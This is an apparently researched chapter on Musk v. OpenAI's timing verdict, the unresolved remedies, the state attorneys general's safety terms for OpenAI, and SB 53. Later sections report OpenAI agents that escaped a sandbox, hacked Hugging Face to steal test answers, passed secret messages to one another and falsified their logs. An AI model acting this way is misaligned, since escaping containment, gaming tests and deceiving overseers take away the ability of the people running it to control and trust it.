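No claim in the case required anyone to test OpenAI's systems or decide how dangerous they were. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. On that view, Musk's lawyers could use GPT-4 Turbo against Altman without showing that it was dangerous.

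## The verdict on timing and the remedies never decided

The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, and that finding defeated every claim in the trial. They did not have to say whether they believed Musk, Altman or any other witness about the charity. A statute of limitations protects people from having to answer for events that witnesses have half forgotten, and lets them make plans on the assumption that nobody will still object. A late claim fails even if it is strong and matters to the public.

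### Three claims and three cut-off dates

Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported the periods she told them to apply:

| Claim | Against | Time allowed | Date of suit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
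| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Musk lost a claim if he knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he could bring it. Microsoft's date differs because he did not sue the company until November 2024. (At one point the article puts Microsoft's cut-off in 2022, but three years before November 2024 is November 2021.) The unjust enrichment claim has the shorter period because Musk based it on an unwritten understanding, and California allows two years to sue over an unwritten obligation.

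The limitations period usually starts when the last event needed for the claim happens. Musk made his last payment on 14 September 2020. OpenAI argued before trial that this date alone defeated his unjust enrichment claim, since even a three-year period starting then would have ended in September 2023, almost eleven months before he sued.

Musk therefore depended on the discovery rule. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes the rule, under which the time limit for suing does not start to run until the claimant "discovers, or has reason to discover," the claim. Because having reason to discover the claim is enough, a claimant who ignores clear signs gets no extra time.

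If Musk should have realised what was happening on 11 March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, he would have had until March 2021 to sue for unjust enrichment and until March 2022 to sue for breach of trust. His August 2024 suit would then have been more than two years late on both claims. If he had no reason to suspect a breach until Microsoft's $10 billion deal in January 2023, the deadlines would have been January 2025 and January 2026, and both claims would have been in time.

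### What Musk knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from the January order. OpenAI and Musk disagreed more about what the events meant than about whether they happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled" |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit; Musk does not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company; Musk does not reply |
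| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and complains in public that Microsoft has captured OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| *5 August 2021* | *Cut-off for breach of charitable trust* |
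| *14 November 2021* | *Cut-off for aiding and abetting* |
| *5 August 2022* | *Cut-off for unjust enrichment* |
| Late 2022 | By his own account, Musk worries that Altman is trying to "steal the charity" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |

The three claims had different deadlines, but nothing in this list falls between the cut-off dates, so in practice the claims raised the same question of whether the events up to March 2021 had given Musk enough reason to sue.

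At least on these dates, Musk also lost little by withdrawing his earlier suit, which he filed in San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. Counting back from that filing, the cut-offs would have been in early 2021 and early 2022, so everything he was sent or said up to September 2020 would still have come too early. Only Microsoft's second investment would have moved inside the three-year period, and Musk said that deal had not troubled him.

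Musk's suspicion in 2017 was weak evidence against him because OpenAI had not yet created a for-profit company, and Altman and Brockman were reassuring him that they would keep the nonprofit. The term sheet, which set out the main terms on which investors would put in money, was more damaging because Altman had sent it to Musk personally six years before Musk sued.

The public events probably hurt Musk's case even more, because they concerned both terms he said he had attached to his gifts. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that investors could earn returns from its work. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote that this "does seem like the opposite of open". By his own account of what he was promised, he had reason to doubt both terms eleven months before the earliest cut-off.

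The better Musk's lawyers proved that he had insisted on a nonprofit in 2017, the harder it was for them to explain why he did not object when OpenAI set up a for-profit in 2019. The defendants had a milder version of the same problem, as Local News Matters pointed out, because they had to argue that Musk had long known of a wrong that they also said never happened. Those positions are compatible, though, since a defendant can argue that he broke no promise and that, if he did, the other side noticed years ago.

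Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen relied heavily on Musk's remark that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. If Musk knew enough to sue Microsoft when he wrote it, the three-year deadline for suing passed in September 2023, about fourteen months before he added the company to the case.

### Musk's reply

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how much. The Ringer (2026) reported that he described three "phases" of slowly realising that OpenAI's leaders were making money from it, with the last beginning around 2022. The article called this account lazy and said it failed to hold the jury's attention. Musk said that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals had not seemed like violations to him. Steven Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument.

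There was real evidence that Musk had not known everything. In March 2019, Altman told him about the capped-profit company and wrote that its investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the details of the cap, which was above $250 billion, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. A donor who heard only that profits were capped might reasonably have thought the charity was still the main beneficiary.

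But the limitations period could start before Musk knew everything. He had the term sheet and the draft announcement, and nothing in the order suggests that he asked what the cap was. People close to him were also receiving information about OpenAI's plans, and his employee Shivon Zilis was on its board. A donor who knew less could have made the same argument with more success.

Musk had a better argument about the 2023 deal itself. If that deal was a new breach of trust, he could not have discovered it before January 2023, so the three-year period for suing over it could not have started earlier. California law gives this argument some support. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which the judge quoted for the discovery rule, a customer said Canon had repeatedly overcharged him for copies. The California Supreme Court let him sue over the recent charges even though he had noticed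 the first ones too long ago to sue over them.

The 2023 deal was Microsoft's third investment on broadly similar lines, which made Musk's case harder. Jurors who thought the original wrong was putting a profit-making company inside a charity could see the deal as a continuation of that wrong. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline, according to Law360. If the trust consisted only of his $38 million and OpenAI had used it all by 2021, there was none left to misuse in 2023. Musk would have had to show that the trust also covered the technology his money had helped pay for, which is a much larger claim.

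### The verdict of 18 May

The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The questions about timing came first because the answers could make the others unnecessary. Both sides had agreed to the form in advance, The Ringer reported, so Musk's lawyers would find it hard to object to the order of the questions.

The jurors, who had to be unanimous, found that Musk knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, according to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026). This finding also defeated the unjust enrichment claim, which had a later cutoff in August 2022. The jurors did not necessarily think he had lied about when he understood what was going on, since under the instructions it was enough that he should have known.

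The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it, or whether they had unfairly kept the benefit of his money. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) called these questions the core of the case in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) described three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's history that made no difference to the outcome.

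Both sides could easily overstate the result. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", but no jury or judge has found that. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, was more careful. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said his clients were happy with the decision even though it left open whether they had stayed true to the mission.

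The claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders break their duties failed because it depended on the trust claim. Once Musk could no longer hold the leaders liable for the breach, the court treated the claim against Microsoft as gone too. This reasoning has a small gap, because the trust claim was found to be too late, not disproved, and OpenAI's leaders might in principle have broken a trust with Microsoft's help. But the claim against Microsoft had its own cut-off date, and Musk had complained about Microsoft's influence fourteen months before it, so he would very likely have lost on timing there as well.

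Although the jury was only advisory, Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as soon as the clerk had read it. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." She had also reached her own view of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that a substantial amount of it supported the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot."

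In January, OpenAI had asked the judge to throw out Musk's fraud and unjust enrichment claims on the same ground. She refused, but at that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. In May, she and the jury were free to decide which account they believed, and they had also watched Musk try to explain the gap.

### What Musk asked for

Two weeks before the trial, Musk was still changing the remedies he wanted. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported the defendants' complaint that his revisions disrupted their preparation. Gonzalez Rogers then indicated that she might hear liability and remedies separately, as she eventually did.

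By the time the jury heard the case, Musk was asking for disgorgement, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit business. He told the jury that he wanted no damages for himself and that any award would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, The Next Web reported. He could cite this against the charge that he was suing for money, but it didn't address the charge that he wanted to damage a competitor.

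Disgorgement is based on what the defendant gained, whereas compensation is based on what the claimant lost. Musk could hardly have lost much more than the $38 million he had donated. The figure most often reported for his claim, $134 billion, is about 3,500 times that amount.

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had credited him with 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value, based on factors such as his early funding. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so that share would be $250 billion to $375 billion. The published totals are much lower, so Musk's side probably applied the percentages to something smaller, perhaps the nonprofit's stake. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, and 50 to 75 percent of it is $65 billion to $97.5 billion. The rest of the published totals could be a sum sought from Microsoft.

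The reports of the total differ, but not by as much as they seem to:

- The Mendocino Voice gives $134 billion as the amount that Musk wanted from all the defendants together. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) has "up to" $134 billion, which suggests that this was the top of a range.
- Michigan Public and Fortune used $150 billion. They may have rounded up, or the claim may have grown with OpenAI's value. By the time of the trial the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and three quarters of that is $150 billion, though the match could be a coincidence.
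- Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* refers to "hundreds of billions of dollars in damages". That is too high for either total, and "damages" is also the wrong word for money that Musk wanted the defendants to hand over to a charity.

One serious problem with Wazzan's method is that the shares it assigns to different contributors could add up to much more than 100%. Several people and companies made contributions without which OpenAI would be worth far less today. Sutskever led the research and Microsoft supplied most of the early capital, and an expert working for either of them could presumably have used the same method to justify a large percentage too.

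The other problem is that he valued what Musk put into OpenAI, whereas disgorgement is supposed to remove what the defendants gained by doing wrong. Musk's early support would have been valuable to OpenAI even if it had kept every promise he says it made. To measure the gain from a breach, an expert would have to compare the real OpenAI with one that had remained an open-source charity, which might never have raised enough money to build ChatGPT. Musk could argue that almost all of the defendants' wealth therefore came from the breach, while OpenAI could argue that the charity would have had nothing to own without the for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers never had to settle that dispute or choose a figure.

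Paying the money to the nonprofit would also have been partly circular. If OpenAI's business paid $100 billion to the nonprofit, which owned 26 percent of it, the business would be worth about $100 billion less and the nonprofit's shares would lose $26 billion in value. The nonprofit would be $74 billion better off, at the expense of employees, Microsoft and the other investors. It would have gained the full amount only from payments that Microsoft, Altman or Brockman made with their own money.

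### What the remedies could have changed about safety

A large payment to the foundation would have made it richer without making it more independent. The foundation already had the legal power to appoint and remove every director of the business. The money could have paid for research on AI safety, if the board chose to spend it that way. The payment would also have reduced the personal fortunes that Musk's lawyers blamed for OpenAI's change of direction. It would have given founders at other AI companies a strong reason to be careful about converting a charity. But a business that had just lost $100 billion would need to raise more capital, and its new investors would expect a return.

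Removing Altman was more closely connected to safety, because former directors and colleagues had testified that he withheld information from the people overseeing him. A board can supervise more effectively if the chief executive tells it about products before releasing them. A court order would also have been harder to reverse than the board's decision to remove him in November 2023.

Still, the judge could not have replaced Altman with someone more careful. The foundation's board would presumably have chosen his successor, and nearly all of its members also sat on the board of the business. Employees could have followed Altman to a new company, where no charity would have had any control over him. Several witnesses who distrusted him had also thought that losing him would destroy OpenAI. Removing Brockman would have dealt with the conflict between money and mission that he recorded in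 his notes, but thousands of other employees owned shares too.

Reversing the restructuring could have changed the most, though its effect would have depended on how far back the court went. If the court had cancelled only the changes of October 2025, OpenAI would have returned to being a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, the structure it had when it released ChatGPT without telling its board in advance. The old limit that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights would also have returned. This would have mattered for safety if the nonprofit had wanted to hold back a very powerful system, because Microsoft could not have insisted on selling it.

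Returning OpenAI to the charity it was in 2018 would have been far more drastic. Without investors' capital, it could hardly have kept training the largest models. People who think the industry is moving too fast might welcome that, but other companies, including Musk's, would have continued, and OpenAI's researchers could have joined them. If the court had also enforced Musk's open-source term, OpenAI might have had to publish models it considered too dangerous to release.

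Before ordering any of this, the judge would have had to consider employees and investors who had bought or earned shares in good faith. She might well have refused to break up the company even if Musk had won. OpenAI is also becoming harder to unwind with time. Fortune reported that the verdict could clear the way for the company to sell shares to the public, which would add many owners who had no part in the dispute.

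### The appeal and the remaining claims

The Decoder reported that Musk planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though its headline describes him as already appealing. He said the decision created "a precedent to loot charities", but it set no legal precedent, because a trial court's finding about what one donor knew does not bind other courts.

A losing party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim in the case, and the second phase of this one was still open. A judge can make an exception by entering a final judgment on some of the claims if she sees no good reason for delay. Molo said after the verdict that he expected to ask for this exception. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers has entered such a judgment or written fuller findings, or whether Musk has filed the announced appeal.

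If Musk appeals, the finding on timing will be hard to overturn. Under the federal rules, a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings of fact, and an appeals court sets them aside only if they are clearly wrong. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk faced a difficult appeal for this reason. When Musk knew enough to sue is mostly a question of fact, and the term sheet, the emails and his public remarks all support her finding.

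Musk would do better with a question of law, which the appeals judges decide afresh. One possibility is whether the 2023 deal was a new breach with its own three-year period. If the jury instructions got that wrong, both the jury and the judge may have asked the wrong question. In an unrelated case over what a judge had told jurors about Musk's knowledge, the Ninth Circuit (2024) explained how it reviews jury instructions. It decides for itself whether an instruction misstated the law, but gives the trial judge more latitude when the complaint is only that the wording was misleading. Even a real mistake does not lead to a new trial if it was probably harmless. The court found no error in that case that justified a new trial.

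Winning the appeal would not give Musk any of the remedies he seeks. OpenAI could still argue that he had no right to sue, because Gonzalez Rogers arguably went beyond existing California law in letting him. If that argument failed, someone would have to decide whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI's leaders breached it. Because the jury was advisory, Gonzalez Rogers might be able to decide this herself from the evidence she has already heard. She would return to the remedies hearing, which she abandoned on 18 May, only after those questions were decided.

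Nine of Musk's original counts, some of them brought by xAI, remained for the second phase. They include a false-advertising claim and allegations that OpenAI and Microsoft made agreements to restrain competition, tried to monopolise the market and sold services below cost. OpenAI's counterclaims accuse Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business prospects, and he was still contesting them in August 2026. None of these claims requires a decision about how safe OpenAI's models are. The court may have to examine how OpenAI described itself to the public, but only to decide whether it misled people for commercial advantage.

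Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI separately. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, and Musk's social media company X Corp also brought an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI. Musk's companies had resolved their claims against Apple by mid-September, but their case against OpenAI was continuing (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026).

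## What state attorneys general obtained and can enforce

Musk sued too late, and an appeals court might have held that a donor could not sue at all. Both obstacles are smaller for state attorneys general. They can enforce a charity's purpose without having donated to it, and California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, whereas Musk had three. If counted from March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, the ten years would end in March 2029.

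The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring instead of suing, and obtained promises about safety that Musk had never made a condition of his donations.

### Why two states supervise one charity

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Under that law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

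California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI operates and holds its assets there. The state's law on supervising charities expressly covers nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or own property in California. OpenAI had argued in the Musk case that a different California statute applied only to nonprofits organised in the state, but it could not make that argument about this law.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. In December a California deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit. He cited clauses in its articles under which those assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California attorney general is investigating OpenAI’s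 conversion to a for-profit company*. These clauses were a much firmer basis than Musk's emails. They restricted everything the charity owned, so California did not have to prove that a donor had attached conditions to $38 million.

### Why California would not join Musk

Musk and Shivon Zilis asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name. With that status, they would not have had to argue about whether a donor has standing. Bonta's office refused the request on 14 April 2025, and OpenAI told the court the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

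Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk had not shown how the suit would serve the public. She also objected that a relator generally has "no personal stake in the relief sought", whereas Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for himself, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She was presumably referring to the $97 billion bid his group had made two months earlier. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports his lawyer's reply that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. Musk asked Noble to reconsider, but she replied in June that the law gave her no basis for doing so, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

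The refusal was sensible because Musk owned a competitor and had just tried to buy the assets he wanted the state to help him protect. But Noble was deciding only whether he was a suitable person to represent the public. Noble's office was still investigating the restructuring, so if OpenAI hoped the judge would read the letter as a view on the merits, it overstated the letter's value.

Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

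### The terms of October 2025

Neither state approved the restructuring in so many words. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection". In a memorandum dated 27 October, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) agreed not to object, provided that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete. The two sets of terms mostly overlap:

| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
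| Company's board | The foundation alone appoints the directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds its special "Class N" shares | The foundation alone appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Safety questions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The same |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the foundation and can halt a release; a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions | It belongs to the foundation and can halt a release |
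| Separate directors | Within a year, two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, have no seat on the company's board | The same |
| OpenAI Charter | The company will publish it | The company will use its principles to carry out the mission |
| Notice to the state | 21 days' written notice of four kinds of change | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |

Besides its power over appointments, the foundation must give written approval before the company can change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. However, the foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares, and the foundation would then lose most of its powers. It would probably have to notify California first, because a change of control is one of the four events that require notice. The others are a change to the company's mission, a weakening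 of the Class N shares, and a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The rule on safety questions bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests at all, whereas they would normally balance profit against a public purpose. How much this changes depends on which decisions count as safety issues, and the directors will usually decide that themselves. Delaying a model because it might help people build weapons obviously counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers spending computing power on a new product when safety researchers also want it.

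Even where the rule clearly applies, it limits the reasons directors can act on more than what they can decide. A director could sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and vote to release a risky model for that reason. Stuart Russell told the jury about this pressure to race.

The committee's powers are more concrete. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all company board meetings and must receive the information the company's directors receive, plus any additional safety information they are given. These rights respond fairly directly to the complaint by former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley that the board had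 depended on Altman for information.

The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. In April 2026 only one foundation director was not on the company's board, and that had to be Kolter, because the committee's chair may not sit on it. Any other director on the committee would also have been on the company's board. The states gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second foundation director who is not on that board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training, from the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers, in putting the mission first.

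Delaware got the better wording on the charter. OpenAI promises in the charter, among other things, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead, but publishing such a promise doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it.

### Who can enforce the terms

California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes over the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so the state would probably ask for an order to comply. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The 21 days' notice gives the state time to seek an injunction but no express veto, and the foundation must pay for any experts the state hires during that period.

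As the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, Jennings could sue the foundation's directors if they neglected their duties, but she did not name a court or a penalty when she announced Delaware's conditions.

Either state would find it harder to hold the company's directors accountable. The rule that they consider only the mission on safety questions belongs in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is usually shareholders who sue over a breach of a certificate. The foundation is a shareholder, but nearly the same people sat on both boards, so its directors would have been deciding whether to sue themselves. Most of the other shareholders bought or earned their shares to make money and have little reason to complain that the board was too relaxed about safety. If the foundation also did nothing, an attorney general could accuse its directors of failing the charity, but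 would have to prove that both boards had failed.

Nobody else can enforce the memorandum, which applies only to the state and OpenAI. A researcher who learned that the company had overruled the committee could tell Bonta's office but could not sue under the memorandum's terms. The public gets a report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission. Bonta's office gets more, including meetings with senior managers every quarter and with a committee of the foundation's board twice a year.

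### What the critics said

In April 2025, several former OpenAI employees signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter asking the attorneys general to stop the original plan. The signatories objected that the plan would give control of AGI, and the profits from it, to a company with duties to its shareholders. They wanted the nonprofit to keep its legal control and its claim to AGI itself, and investors' returns to stay capped.

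By that measure the states got about half of what the signatories wanted. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, and the rule on safety questions partly puts the mission above profit. But the profit cap disappeared, and Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI that the earlier contracts had excluded. Someone who mainly feared a reckless release might accept that exchange, but it would not satisfy a person whose main fear was that a few investors would own the most valuable technology in history.

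A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. It mainly argued that it needed investors' money.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected to the final deal, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That isn't quite right, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. But he returned within five days, which is arguably better evidence for Weissman's view than if the board had never acted. Other experts and advocates told CalMatters, in *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, that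 the for-profit could still end up "calling the shots" in many ways.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff attacked the states for making a "hastily arranged deal", according to *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). By then, Jennings had spent more than a year on the deal. She told critics in general that it put safety first and treated the nonprofit fairly. Bonta made a similar claim in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

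The states also had to weigh the risk of suing to block the restructuring, since a judge might have found, as Gonzalez Rogers did in March 2025, that the outcome was uncertain. Settling gave them powers over safety that no charity statute provides. It also gave OpenAI the transaction it wanted, and once that was complete the states had much less to bargain with.

### The terms in use

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, while testing their ability to hack. The agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system with no internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When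 Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

The safety committee's remit includes development, so it had authority over how OpenAI ran such tests. It is not publicly known whether the committee had examined this one beforehand. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the groups agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI also restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Their report therefore cannot show whether the committee did its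 job.

Weeks later, OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). In September it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The states wanted the committee to be able to force this kind of decision. But OpenAI presented the cancellation as its own choice, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), and it is unclear whether the committee was involved.

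The committee may have influenced the decision without giving an order, because managers who know it can block a release have a reason to withdraw a weak model first. Management also had commercial reasons for caution two months after the hack became public. The committee's power will be tested when management wants to release a model and the committee does not.

### When a safety plan becomes a legal duty

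The 2025 terms bind only OpenAI. They exist only because it began as a charity, so no attorney general could have demanded them from Musk's company xAI. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, Bonta had to rely on his general powers, and he sent a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, as Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

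California had meanwhile passed an industry-wide law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about whether they do. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days.

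The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks. A company that writes a modest plan therefore takes on few obligations. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach on the ground that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, while waiting for certainty could leave people exposed. On this view, the law's first purpose is to produce evidence for better laws later. The drawback is that companies choose what to promise, and being legally bound by their promises gives them a reason to word them loosely.

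The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.0002 percent of the value of a $500 billion company, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and members of the public cannot use SB 53 to make a developer follow its plan. Employees can bring their own case if a company punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

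New York and Illinois have copied much of this. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It gives private people no right to sue for violations either. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own plan, whereas California's attorney general mostly has to wait for a complaint, a leak or an accident.

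### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the civil society group that had accused OpenAI of hypocrisy over Stuart Russell, made the first prominent allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

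The framework requires extra safeguards for models at that level, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for models that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report it published with the model.

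Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported Musk's request for an injunction, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

OpenAI's position is weakest on timing. If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its framework meant, the framework hardly constrains the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have openly amended the framework beforehand. Still, a judge would hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, particularly one it wrote for itself before the law existed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires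 so little.

Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or finding on the complaint seems to have become public since.

### A hack that did not have to be reported

The Hugging Face hack exposed a different weakness in SB 53. At a state legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

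Arnold and Llerena explain that the threshold is so high because of how all three state laws define a critical safety incident. The laws use the same four categories, and three of them require someone to have suffered actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. In July they thought that the hack might qualify as this kind of deception and as having happened outside such a test, but they doubted that it showed a material increase in risk.

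The evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR's investigation, published after the hearing, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. So Snow's conclusion now depends largely on whether the hack showed a materially greater risk of mass death or enormous damage. He may be right that it did not, but hundreds of agents co-operated to escape a laboratory, which is at least some evidence of such a risk.

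The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, since the law requires little more than a date and a short description. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk they find in using their models internally, and those summaries could have been more informative. But the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check what OpenAI submitted.

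State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026). Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats".

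### California sues OpenAI

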